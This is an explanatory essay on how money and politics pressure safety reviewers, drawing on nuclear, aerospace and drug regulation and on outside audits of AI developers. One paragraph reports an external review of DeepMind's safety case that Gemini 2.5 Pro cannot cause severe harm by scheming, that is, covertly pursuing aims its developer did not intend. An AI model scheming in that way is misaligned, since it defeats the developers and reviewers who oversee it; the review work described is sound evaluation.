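# Economic and Political Pressure on Reviewers to Accept Safety Claims

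## What safety reviewers decide and how pressure reaches them

In many industries, a company may not put a dangerous product into use until somebody outside the company has examined its claim that the product is safe enough. Aviation authorities do this for airliners, nuclear regulators for reactors, and drug agencies for medicines. Outside assessors have begun to do something similar for AI systems, usually under contracts with the developers. The company making the claim is the applicant, and the person or body examining it is the reviewer. A review protects the public only if the reviewer is free to reject the claim. Rejection can cost the applicant a great deal of money and embarrass a government, so both have reasons to make it difficult.

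### The safety case

Reviewers often receive the claim as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The UK Ministry of Defence uses nearly the same definition in its online guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), and adds that the case must be compelling, comprehensible and valid. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the approach to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that before safety cases, assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport mostly meant obeying set design rules. Critics objected that a company could obey every rule without thinking through how its own system might fail.

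In an invented example, a company has built a cable car and wants to run it in winds of up to 60 km/h. Its claim is that the cabin will never swing into a tower in those winds. Its evidence is that the towers stand 1 metre clear of the cabin, and that the cabin never swung more than 0.6 metres in 200 test runs in winds of up to 45 km/h. Its reasoning is that swing grows in proportion to wind speed, so at 60 km/h the cabin will swing 0.8 metres and miss the tower by 0.2 metres.

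The case may fail even if the test runs are sound, because the force of wind rises with the square of its speed. If the cabin's swing does too, it reaches about 1.07 metres at 60 km/h and the cabin hits the tower. Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater, which *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) describes as a reason the evidence may not support the claim. Much of a reviewer's work is looking for defeaters.

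*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review in which six people spent about a day a week for three months examining Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold (losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident). DeepMind had also reasoned that an AI would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm, because people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause it. The reviewers disputed that premise by citing the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems without anyone concealing anything.

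### The possible answers

A reviewer has four answers available. For the cable car they would run as follows:

- Accept: it may run in winds of up to 60 km/h.
- Accept with conditions: it may run, but only up to the 45 km/h that the tests covered.
- Ask for more evidence: the company must first send empty cabins past the towers at 50, 55 and 60 km/h.
- Reject: it may not run on the strength of this case.

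Sometimes the reviewer also makes the final decision, as many regulators do. Buhl and colleagues note that in other cases the reviewer's findings go to a separate decision-maker, such as a company's board, which can overrule them.

Reviewers can spend a long time requesting evidence. In March 2020 the company Oklo applied to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a licence to build and run a very small reactor, the Aurora. The NRC's denial letter, *Oklo Inc* (2022), describes what followed. The staff found gaps immediately, but instead of rejecting the application they created a preliminary stage to fill them, which they expected to take five months. They asked how Oklo had worked out the worst credible accident, and why it believed that the reactor needed no safety-grade equipment to control the reaction, remove heat or contain radioactive material. The process included public meetings,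 audits, written questions and two rounds of reports, with a pause at Oklo's request. In January 2022 the staff denied the application because Oklo had still not supplied the information. Oklo was free to apply again and, as World Nuclear News' *NRC denies Oklo licence application* reported, the staff made no finding on whether the design was safe.

So the NRC refused the Aurora because Oklo had not shown that it was safe, and never called it dangerous. US drug regulation works the same way. Under the rule in the eCFR, an online edition of federal regulations, the government may refuse a drug if tests show that it is unsafe or if the results "do not show" that it is safe. If reviewers had to demonstrate danger before refusing, applicants would benefit from knowing little. The cable car company, which never tested above 45 km/h, would be better off than a rival that tested at 60 km/h and recorded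 a near miss. The applicant also owns the system, the data and the test budget, so it can usually fill a gap in the evidence at far lower cost than the reviewer can.

### The burden of proof and the two errors

The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Under the NRC's long-standing *§ 2.325 Burden of proof*, the applicant normally bears it. A companion rule for one kind of NRC hearing, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 2.1117 Burden of proof* (2010), describes it as the "risk of non-persuasion", meaning that the applicant is denied a licence if nobody is persuaded either way. Buhl and colleagues apply the same presumption to safety cases for AI, where a system counts as unsafe until there is a convincing argument that it is safe.

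A reviewer can make a false acceptance, which means accepting a safety claim that is untrue, or a false rejection, which means rejecting or delaying one that is true. Which error is more common depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 of 100 systems under review are safe. The evidence is conclusive for 74 of them, 70 safe and 4 unsafe. The other 26 include 20 safe systems and 6 unsafe ones, but nobody can tell which are which. If applicants must prove that their systems are safe, the reviewer rejects all 26 and makes 20 false rejections. If the reviewer must prove that a system is unsafe, all 26 are accepted, including the 6 unsafe ones. Whether it is worth rejecting 20 safe systems to stop 6 unsafe ones depends on how much harm each error does. Further testing would reduce the number of unclear cases, but it takes time and money.

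The burden does not let the reviewer refuse at will. Stein points out in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* that the NRC has no authority to withhold a reactor's licence once the reactor meets the stated requirements.

The two errors also come to light at very different speeds. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, and his published summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traced the loss to design flaws that the manufacturers had introduced in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. A safety case drawn up between 2001 and 2005 should have caught the flaws but did not. A false acceptance can go unnoticed for years, or forever if no accident happens. A rejection angers the applicant immediately, and a reviewer who fears blame will notice the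 difference in timing. The anger is not evidence that the rejection was false, since an applicant with an unsafe product may be just as angry, but the reviewer has to deal with it either way.

Sometimes the burden of proof shifts without anyone saying so. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. The rubber seals in the boosters had never flown below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, and the forecast for launch time was about 26. NASA managers asked the engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify the danger, and he could not. According to testimony before the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Robert Lund, the company's vice president for engineering, realised only days later that Thiokol, which had always had to prove to NASA that it was ready to fly,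 had spent that meeting trying to prove that it was not. It failed because the data were inconclusive, and it withdrew its objection. The shuttle broke up soon after launch, killing its crew of seven.

### How pressure arrives

Pressure reaches reviewers through several channels, most obviously money. The applicant may pay the reviewer's fee or supply much of a regulator's budget, and can hint that future work depends on the result. When a deadline arrives, a reviewer with half the answers must either accept what is there or take responsibility for the delay. Reviewers may also be told that a refusal would help a rival company or country, and a minister or newspaper can blame a named official for a stalled project. A reviewer may hope to work for the applicant one day, or may fear losing their present job. Stein recounts that in June 2025 the White House abruptly dismissed an NRC commissioner,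 Christopher Hanson, whose term had four years left. When such influences steadily tilt a regulator towards the industry, scholars call it regulatory capture.

The crudest form of pressure is a plain order to approve. Stein describes a remark that comes close to that. An official whom the Trump administration had placed at the NRC reportedly said he expected the agency to "rubberstamp" reactor designs that the Department of Energy had already approved. Such orders are easy to recognise and tend to cause a row, as this one did with members of Congress and former commissioners.

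An applicant can also use quieter methods that leave the reviewer formally free to decide. It can narrow the scope, so that the cable car's reviewer considers steady winds but not gusts. It can press for softer wording, such as "the clearance merits continued attention" instead of "the clearance is inadequate". It can also hire a more pliable reviewer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) identifies opportunities for all three in the outside assessment of AI companies. Developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information, and readers of the public results often cannot tell whether someone softened or withheld a bad finding. The paper proposes, among other measures, standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor.

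Soft wording is dangerous even when nobody has asked for it. On the morning of the *Challenger* launch, there was ice on the pad, and Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told NASA it could not assure that flying was safe. The president of Rockwell's space transportation division later testified that this meant no. NASA's director of shuttle engineering had not heard it as a no, and the commission that investigated the accident found Rockwell's recommendation ambiguous. The ice did not cause the accident, but the commission still objected that NASA seemed to want Rockwell to prove the launch was dangerous, when Rockwell had said only that it could not assure safety.

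Questions that nobody asks are the hardest to detect. QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had left 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", including the one that proved fatal, and did not disclose this at the handover meetings. QinetiQ's staff asked no searching questions there and signed off the work without reading the reports. Pressure may not be the only cause, since a complacent reviewer can leave the same file as a frightened one. Haddon-Cave found that the defence ministry was under heavy orders to cut costs, but also that people generally believed an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. Haddon-Cave (2017) later listed such prior assumptions of safety among the faults of a regime that had come to produce "paper safety".

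### Telling pressure from persuasion

Applicants are entitled to argue. They know their system better than anyone, reviewers make mistakes, and a reviewer whom no argument could move would be useless. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors in an audit, without undue influence on its conclusions. Pressure changes the verdict without changing the evidence, which includes the reasoning that connects the data to the claim. If the cable car company runs a new test at 60 km/h, or finds a slip in the reviewer's arithmetic, and the reviewer then accepts the case, that is persuasion. If the company mentions that the ski season opens on Friday and that another inspector has a free week, both statements may be true, but neither affects how far the cabin swings. A legislature can properly consider the cost of a lost season when deciding how much risk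 to tolerate, but that cost is not evidence that this cable car is within the limit.

Real cases mix the two. After Thiokol's engineers gave their advice, George Hardy of NASA said that he was appalled by it but would not launch against it. Nobody ordered Thiokol to do anything. Its people left the call for half an hour to confer, and a senior vice president, Jerald Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason testified that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. He cited earlier tests in which seals had held even with large pieces cut out of them, which he thought had not come across before.

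That evidence deserves some weight, but it concerned how much damage a seal could survive. Boisjoly feared that cold seals would move into place too late, and by his account no engineer in the room spoke in favor of launching. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself at NASA's urging, against the views of its own engineers, "to accommodate a major customer".

The commission could compare Thiokol's two recommendations because it had witnesses to both. The company first advised against the launch, then recommended it in a signed fax. Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, the senior NASA officials responsible for the launch, could not make that comparison because neither learned of the first recommendation before liftoff.

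## The case for shielding reviewers from payers, promoters and politicians

Few reviews are followed by an inquiry like the one into *Challenger*, and a reviewer who gave way to pressure may sincerely believe that the evidence was good enough. Supporters of insulation therefore want to remove the pressure beforehand. Insulation means any rule or structure that keeps a reviewer's pay, job or career from depending on the verdict. Many countries insulate judges with secure salaries and tenure. The case for insulating safety reviewers starts with theories of what happens to regulators who lack this protection.

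### How regulators come to favour industry

In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney, soon to be US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, one of the country's first national regulators. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public demand for supervision while supervising very little, and that as it grew older it would increasingly "take the business and railroad view of things". *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) recounts how the letter inspired some of the founders of capture theory, including the political scientist Marver Bernstein. His *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) described a life cycle of regulatory commissions. Public anger at some abuse creates an agency, which is vigorous at first. Then the public loses interest, but the companies keep dealing with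 the agency every day, and it gradually comes to focus on keeping them content. Barry Weingast (1978) proposed a less gloomy version, in which a captured agency can revive once voters start to care about the issue again.

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated ...". One example was the quota on imported oil, which by his figures cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, or about $25 a head. Few people would fight a loss of $25, or even find out about it, whereas the refiners had a strong reason to lobby. Stigler thought it useless to preach to regulators who favoured the railroads. To change their behaviour, he argued, one had to change their political support and "reward commissioners on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers", which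 would insulate them from the industry they regulated.

Stigler was mainly concerned with rules that companies want, such as those that keep out rivals. An applicant with a safety case usually wants weaker scrutiny, and Carpenter and Moss call a tilt in that direction corrosive capture. In both cases, though, the company's gain is concentrated and the harm is spread over many people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that permission to run in stronger winds is worth $2 million a year to the cable car company and adds a 1 in 200,000 chance of death to each of the 200,000 rides it sells a year. On average, one more passenger will die each year. The company has enough at stake to send a lawyer to the hearing, but no individual passenger does.

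Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (1991) models the bargain between a regulator and a firm. A legislature relies on an agency to discover something about the firm that the legislature cannot see for itself. In the model this concerns the firm's costs, but a hidden defect would work much the same way. If disclosure would cost the firm an amount S, the firm will spend up to S to keep the agency quiet. Because the firm has to disguise its favours, each dollar it spends is worth only 1/(1+λ) dollars to the official, where λ measures the waste. To get an honest report, the legislature must make honesty worth at least S/(1+λ) to the official.

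If S is $10 million and λ is 0.25, that comes to $8 million. If strict rules on gifts and later jobs raise λ to 4, it falls to $2 million. Such rules therefore make it cheaper to keep reviewers honest, even if they cannot stop every favour. Carpenter and Moss object that Laffont and Tirole's later book on the subject contains no empirical tests of the theory, and that such models apply poorly to the kinds of capture that matter most for policy.

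The favour can be legal and even implicit. Zingales (2014) argues in *Preventing Economists' Capture* that capture is pervasive because ordinary economic incentives produce it, and that it would be easier to fight if it were only a matter of crime. Carpenter and Moss also describe models in which a regulator wants to serve the public but fears that the industry will retaliate through politicians or the courts.

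### Capture without any payoff

In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. During the case, Citibank's federal regulator proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, so California's limits on such fees did not apply to the bank. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and Citibank won. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the legal scholar James Kwak (2014) counts this among many decisions in which US financial regulators gave banks what they wanted in the years before the crash of 2007–2008. Money and career hopes may explain some of them, but Kwak suggests that many regulators had come to see the world as bankers did, which he calls cultural capture.

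Kwak identifies three ways industry can influence regulators. Regulators trust people they regard as their own kind, defer to people of higher status, and adopt the views of people they meet socially. Laboratory experiments support the first two. Strangers sorted into groups at random or on trivial grounds give more money to members of their own group, and players arbitrarily assigned high status get better deals from the others. Kwak also describes a 2010 visit to a large bank by staff setting up a new consumer protection agency. When a bank executive mistook an on-site employee of the bank's own regulator for a member of that team, the employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

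An anecdote and some games played for small sums cannot show how often this happens in real reviews. In a 2013 blog post, *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, Kwak recalled that the hard part had been telling cultural capture apart from "plain old ideology", and in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) he conceded that regulatory decisions always have too many possible causes. Even the late-fee rule has a reasonable defence, since sparing banks from fifty sets of state rules might lower the cost of credit. If Kwak is right, however, secure pay and tenure are not enough, because a reviewer whom nobody can dismiss may still absorb the applicant's outlook over years of working together.

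### Keeping promoters away from the verdict

When a body that exists to promote a technology rejects it as unsafe, the rejection counts against the body's own success. Supporters of shielding reviewers therefore argue that such a body should not also judge the technology's safety. This reasoning contributed to the break-up of the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and entered international law twenty years later, in Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The article obliges each member country to ensure an "effective separation" between its nuclear regulator and any body concerned with promoting or using nuclear energy. It also requires that the regulator have adequate authority, competence, money and staff.

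The IAEA's *Independence in Regulatory Decision Making* (INSAG-17, 2003), written by a group of experts who advise the agency's head, argues that a nuclear regulator should resemble a court more than an arm of the executive, and that it should be independent of anti-nuclear campaigners as well as of industry and ministries. Under its recommendations, companies may pay for their own regulator, but only through a scheme that gives them no leverage over it, and the parts of government that develop nuclear power should not control the regulator's budget.

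The IAEA advisers wanted the regulator to be accountable. Governments and parliaments would set general safety goals, receive regular reports and correct poor performance, and companies could appeal against decisions. Politicians would stay out of individual safety decisions. The advisers also warned of weaknesses inside the regulator, such as vague safety criteria, thin expertise and reliance on a few senior people. These weaknesses make outside pressure easier to apply, since a reviewer without clear criteria has little basis for refusing a minister.

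Many regulators lack some of these protections. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed 48 regulators in 26 countries and found that 88% received their budgets one year at a time. More than half did not restrict the jobs that professional staff took before or after working there. The survey identified opportunities for undue influence but did not establish how often anyone used them.

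The nuclear writer Jack Devanney rejects separation altogether, arguing that giving the final say to a regulator concerned only with safety means "guaranteed stagnation", because nobody making the decision has to weigh the benefits. If a bureaucracy must be in charge, Devanney would make one agency responsible for both supplying the power and deciding how safe it must be. One reply is that a legislature can weigh the benefits when it sets the standard, and leave a separate body to decide whether a particular reactor meets it. That works only if the standard is clear enough for the reviewer to apply without weighing the benefits again.

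Separation does not take reviewers out of politics either. Stein points out that the NRC was designed to be independent of industry but not fully independent of elected officials. Presidents choose the commissioners, the Senate confirms them, and past presidents have used appointments to make nuclear rules stricter or looser. Stein accepts this as a legitimate check, as long as it stays above the technical review of individual applications.

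### What the former nuclear regulators argued

Columbia University's energy policy centre held a private discussion among former NRC commissioners and senior staff on 24 February 2026. Over the previous year, the White House had dismissed a commissioner and many staff had left. *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Bowen and Ponangi, 2026) summarises the discussion without naming the speakers.

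Much of the discussion concerned public trust. One participant feared that nuclear power would not survive without it. According to one speaker, engineers at the company that ran Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant had known before the 2011 disaster that a 16-metre tsunami was possible, and the regulator had not acted. The public then lost confidence in nuclear power. Another speaker added that even after Japan had created new processes and structures, it took years to restart just a quarter of its reactors. On this argument, the industry itself needs a regulator that can refuse it. One participant also warned companies that a future president who disliked nuclear power could use a weakened NRC against them.

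The participants also thought that political control would damage reactor exports. Foreign regulators have asked the NRC to help them gain more authority at home, and the US government uses the agency's reputation to promote American reactors over Chinese and Russian ones. If other countries conclude that the NRC approves what the White House wants, its approval will be less helpful in selling American reactors.

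One participant also argued that if commissioners cannot act without fear of dismissal, their staff may doubt that management will support an unwelcome finding. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly about commissioners in 1935, when it held that an official who serves at another's pleasure "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence".

Participants were also uneasy about a new route to a reactor licence through the Department of Energy, because it would let applicants choose their regulator. Kwak describes a similar problem in banking, where one agency seems to have attracted fee-paying banks by promising lax regulation.

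These were former officials defending the institution they had worked for, and the summary includes no example of a review that staff had softened. One participant thought the changes did not necessarily pose an immediate safety concern. The danger might appear later, when the people responsible had left government and could not be held to account. The argument about trust is the easiest to check, because it implies that confidence in nuclear power should fall if the public sees the NRC as weak. Japan is weaker evidence for this argument than it seems, since a meltdown might have destroyed confidence under any regulator.

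### The same argument for AI

Brundage and colleagues want auditors of AI companies to be "free from commercial or political influence", partly because much of the evidence about an advanced AI system is legitimately confidential. Outsiders can check some of the NRC's work because it publishes applications and its staff's comments on them, but readers of an AI audit have to take the auditor's word for what the confidential evidence shows. They have little reason to trust the auditor if the company could replace it after an unfavorable report.

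They therefore propose that auditors disclose their financial ties to developers, and that people moving between developers and auditors observe a cooling-off period. They call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Like the former nuclear regulators, they argue that credible scrutiny would help the industry, because customers and investors would have better reason to trust its products. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI developers, including METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from a larger market for audits, though the proposed restrictions would also apply to those organisations.

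### How good the evidence for capture is

Stigler's evidence was weaker than his thesis required. He compared the weight limits that US states placed on trucks in the early 1930s, and found stricter limits in states where railroads carried freight over shorter distances. Trucks competed with trains mainly on short journeys, so the pattern suggested that railroads had influenced the limits. Carrigan and Coglianese offer an innocent explanation in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Thinly populated states tend to have long rail journeys, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there, so a legislature that cared only about the public might have set the same limits. Within about a decade of Stigler's article, the United States had also lifted many of the controls on airlines and trucking that were supposed to serve those industries.

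Carpenter and Moss think that people allege capture far too readily. Bank supervisors missed toxic loans while their staff were moving back and forth to Wall Street, which makes capture plausible but does not prove it. As proof, they would require an account of the public interest that others could challenge, evidence that policy shifted from that interest towards the industry's, and evidence that the industry deliberately caused an appreciable part of the shift. They consider US airline regulation before the late 1970s probably the best-documented American case, but even there they find industry action hard to prove. Olney's letter does not prove capture either, since it records only what one lawyer expected.

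They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new system, from weak capture, where regulation still does more good than harm. They suspect weak capture is common. If so, evidence of industry influence is usually a reason to repair a safety regulator rather than abolish it.

Carpenter and Moss's test for capture suits long-run policy better than single verdicts, because it requires repeated bias that someone brought about on purpose. A reviewer who gives way once, on the evening before a deadline, is not captured under this test, but may still have approved a fatal design. Carpenter and Moss accept that their test may miss some real cases of capture.

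### What the view predicts

Supporters of insulation do not need to prove that whole agencies are captured. Their view has narrower implications, which evidence could contradict:

- If the applicant chooses or pays the reviewer, the reviewer should accept more cases than an independent reviewer would on the same evidence.
- The extra acceptances should include false ones. If the additional products turn out to be just as safe as the rest, the dependent reviewers have merely avoided false rejections.
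- A reviewer who faces a deadline, hopes for a job in the industry or can be dismissed at will should be more lenient than a colleague with similar cases and no such worry.
- If cultural capture matters, reviewers should become more lenient the longer they work beside one applicant, even when they have nothing to gain.

Simply comparing approval rates could mislead, because applicants with weak cases have the most reason to look for lenient reviewers. Assigning reviewers at random would avoid that problem.

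## The case that reviewers are too cautious and should answer for delay

Critics of insulating reviewers from outside pressure reply that reviewers already face strong pressure to refuse. A reviewer who accepts a false safety claim may face a public inquiry, but one who rejects a true claim usually hears only from the applicant, because the people who would have used the product don't find out what they lost. On this view, a deadline or an impatient minister can correct an existing bias toward refusal.

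### Blame without credit

In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, a report commissioned by the British prime minister, the economist John Fingleton (2025) blamed high costs and delays partly on a system that "punishes failure but cannot reward success". According to a passage that the economist John Cochrane (2021) posted on a blog, the NRC's staff are strongly pro-nuclear but "get no credit for approving new plants" and take the blame for any problems. Josiah Neeley, interviewed for the R Street Institute's *A Nuclear Renaissance?*, thinks the NRC would not regard a future without new plants as a failure, since a reactor that is never built cannot melt down.

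Career incentives could make a reviewer reject too many systems, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a false acceptance harms the public ten times as much as a false rejection. The public then does best if the reviewer accepts any system with less than a 1 in 11 chance of being unsafe. But if a false acceptance harms the reviewer's career a hundred times as much as a false rejection, a reviewer who thinks only of that career will insist on a chance below 1 in 101, and will refuse many systems that the public would be better off having. If false rejections became ten times as harmful to the reviewer's career, the two thresholds would match. If they became a hundred times as harmful, the reviewer would accept any system more likely to be safe than not.

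The argument that reviewers should answer for delay justifies some pressure on them, but nobody has measured how much. Applicants push hardest where they have the most money at stake, which may not be where the public has the most to gain.

The argument also assumes that reviewers fear a distant accident more than an angry applicant today. Fingleton offers one reason they might, which is that British nuclear companies rarely challenge their regulators. The companies fear delay and damage to their reputation, and many are near-monopolies with little incentive to cut costs. One company told the review that it had rejected a modular building method that could have saved substantial time and money. It did so partly because it believed the regulator would dislike the method, although the regulator told the review that nobody had asked.

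### What caution costs in nuclear power

Britain has not completed a reactor since 1995, and Fingleton calls it the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects. British law requires companies to reduce a risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and Fingleton found many measures that went far beyond that requirement. At Winfrith, a closed reactor site, an approved plan for removing asbestos was withdrawn after four years of work because of a change of regulator. The site operator had to obtain a second asbestos licence, although its contractor already held one. The work did not change, but the 12-month delay and its consequences cost about £8.5 million.

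Fingleton also thinks that excessive caution can make plants less safe. Safety cases have grown so long and technical that people may no longer be able to see which hazards matter. *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025) makes a related argument, drawing on a June 2025 workshop of former NRC commissioners, managers and staff, that keeping to sensible timelines and concentrating on the largest risks helps safety. Outsiders cannot fully check Fingleton's examples, because the review withheld the supporting evidence so that people would speak openly. The government has nevertheless accepted all 47 recommendations in principle. It expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*.

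The passage on Cochrane's blog gives an older American example, the Sequoyah plant. Builders started it in 1968, expecting to finish in 1973 for $300 million. It opened in 1981 and cost $1.7 billion. By 1974, government auditors had counted 23 cases in which changed requirements forced the builders to add a structure or component, or to tear one out and rebuild it. Inflation explains part of the cost increase, since US consumer prices rose about 2.6-fold between 1968 and 1981. The count does not show which changes made the plant safer.

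Delay may do the most harm to people who breathe the pollution from whatever generates electricity in the meantime. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reactor would replace coal plants whose pollution kills 160 people a year. Two extra years of review would then lead to 320 deaths. If the extra review halved a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would kill 10,000 people, it would save five lives on average, far fewer than the delay would take.

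The answer changes if reviewers find a flaw that had a 1 in 20 chance of causing the same accident, because fixing it saves 500 lives on average. It also changes if the reactor would have replaced wind farms, or if the company could never have afforded to build it. So the number of lives lost to slow review depends on whether review is what stops reactors from being built.

### The new mission and the White House's reasons

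In the United States, this argument has changed the law. President Biden signed the ADVANCE Act on 9 July 2024, and a paper by Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff says the agency had one year to update its mission statement. The new statement had to provide that licensing be efficient and "not unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. Axios' *What ADVANCE means for nuclear* (2024) called this perhaps the bill's biggest and most controversial change, but Utility Dive reported that the Senate passed the bill overwhelmingly. According to the NRC's *About ADVANCE Act*, the agency's mission is now to protect the public "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology.

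The Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear research organisation, thinks the change was overdue. While working out how to comply, the NRC argued that it had no authority to consider public benefits in its decisions. The institute's *Considering Nuclear Energy's Benefit to Society* argues that the agency has had the authority and the duty to do so since its creation, and has neglected the duty. Stein likewise describes the NRC's mission as protecting the public while maximising nuclear technology's contribution to the general welfare.

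President Trump made a harsher version of the case in Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, signed on 23 May 2025. He wrote that between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorised 133 reactors that companies later completed, but that only two of the reactors the NRC has authorised since then have entered commercial operation. He complained that the NRC bills applicants by the hour, so longer reviews bring in more fees, and that it tried to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without properly weighing the drawbacks of such caution. He noted that other energy sources carry risks too, such as pollution. He also wanted nuclear power to reduce dependence on geopolitical rivals and to supply industries such as AI.

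One of the complaints was about the NRC's scientific assumption that any dose of radiation does some harm, in proportion to its size. Under this assumption, lowering any dose reduces the risk, so a cautious reviewer can always ask for a lower one. Trump called the assumption unsound and told the agency to reconsider it. Scientists dispute how harmful very small doses are, but even a reviewer who accepts the assumption can conclude that a further reduction costs too much.

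The order instructed the NRC to rewrite its rules, set fixed deadlines and consider economic and national-security benefits alongside safety.

### Why so few reactors were built

In *Trump’s “wins” on nuclear power are losses for taxpayers and public safety*, a response to leaked drafts of the orders, Edwin Lyman (2025) accused the administration of scapegoating the NRC for the industry's "inability to raise sufficient capital and competently manage large, complex projects". Lyman is a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and a long-standing critic of the nuclear industry. *A Step Too Far*, published by The Steady State, a group of former national security officials, adds that rising costs and unreliable supply chains drove utilities towards natural gas and renewables.

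The licensing record partly supports the claim that reviewers are too cautious. According to the NRC's *Combined License Holders for New Reactors*, the agency licensed 14 large reactors between 2012 and 2018. Two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, now operate. None of the other 12 has been completed, although the NRC approved them all. The companies behind six of them asked the NRC to cancel their licences, and nobody has built the six that are still licensed. Even Vogtle went far over budget and, by Lyman's account, needed $12 billion in federal loan guarantees.

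A smaller design had the same problem. NuScale was the first company to win NRC certification for a small conventional water-cooled reactor. Lyman puts the estimated cost of its first plant at $9.3 billion for six units of 77 megawatts each, or about $20 million per megawatt. The project collapsed in 2023 because the power would have been too expensive even with tax credits.

Defenders of the over-caution argument can answer that regulation raises costs even for reactors that get a licence. Years of review cost money before the licence is granted, and demanding safety rules make the approved reactor more expensive to build. In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, Roger Pielke lists seven reasons why nuclear plants cost so much more to build than gas plants, starting with the length of licensing and the NRC's fees. But he also points out that gas plants undercut almost everything else on the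 grid when gas is cheap.

Ted Nordhaus, who founded the Breakthrough Institute, observes that progressive supporters of nuclear power now deny that regulation has added much to its cost, while progressive opponents insist that it has. Opponents who think nuclear power is inherently expensive to make safe have no reason to deny that safety rules cost money. They agree with critics of the regulation that it raised costs, but disagree about whether the money was well spent.

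Utilities' finances changed as well. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA* explains that regulated utilities built most American reactors and could recover the cost from their customers, however high it rose. In states that later opened their electricity markets to competition, shareholders carry the risk of rising costs. A company today could therefore decline to build a reactor that its predecessor would have built in 1970, even under identical safety rules.

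Weak demand may have mattered too. The pseudonymous blogger transhumanist_atom_understander argues in *Nuclear may have had bigger problems than over-regulation* (2026) that the 2008 financial crisis hurt American nuclear plans more than cheap gas did, because it stopped the growth in electricity use. France slowed construction when it had more reactors than it needed, and in 1988 it ran them at only 61% of capacity on average. The blogger finds the rival explanations hard to rank. Comparing the years before and after 1978, as the order does, doesn't show which mattered most either, because safety rules, markets and demand all changed in the same period.

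### Answering to elected officials

Another argument is democratic, and would hold even if reviewers struck the right balance. How much risk a country should accept is partly a choice about values, and expertise in reactor physics gives nobody a special right to make it. Fingleton therefore wants the government, rather than individual regulators, to set a national standard for tolerable risk. Trump took the principle further in a separate executive order in February 2025, which Stein describes. He complained that independent agencies exercise too much executive power without answering to the president, and required them to submit regulatory decisions to the White House before finalising them.

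Stein gives an example of insulated officials delaying decisions without consequence. After Congress ordered reforms in 2019, the NRC's commissioners took an average of 270 days to vote on policies and rules submitted by their staff, against an internal standard of 18 to 60 days. They met the standard only 20% of the time. A cyber security rule proposed in 2017 was still pending years later, and the agency withdrew it in 2025. No president tried to remove anyone for these delays, although the law already allowed dismissal for inefficiency or neglect of duty. The example therefore supports using that existing power, but it does not show that a president needs to be able to dismiss commissioners at will.

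Elected officials do not always want faster approvals. Congress once forced the NRC to revoke a policy on risks too small to need regulation. A regulator accountable to elected officials has to follow the politics of the day, which after a serious accident could mean even more caution.

*'Independence does not mean isolation'* (Acharya, 2026) reports that Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, told an energy conference in June 2026 that he agreed with the administration about speeding up licensing but maintained that the agency was not compromising on safety. The title quotes Nieh, who added that the NRC was not cutting itself off from the country's needs. In E&E News' *Trump forces showdown over nuclear regulation*, Allison Macfarlane, a former chair, said that the president's intervention smacked of political interference and would damage public trust, a fear other former regulators shared.

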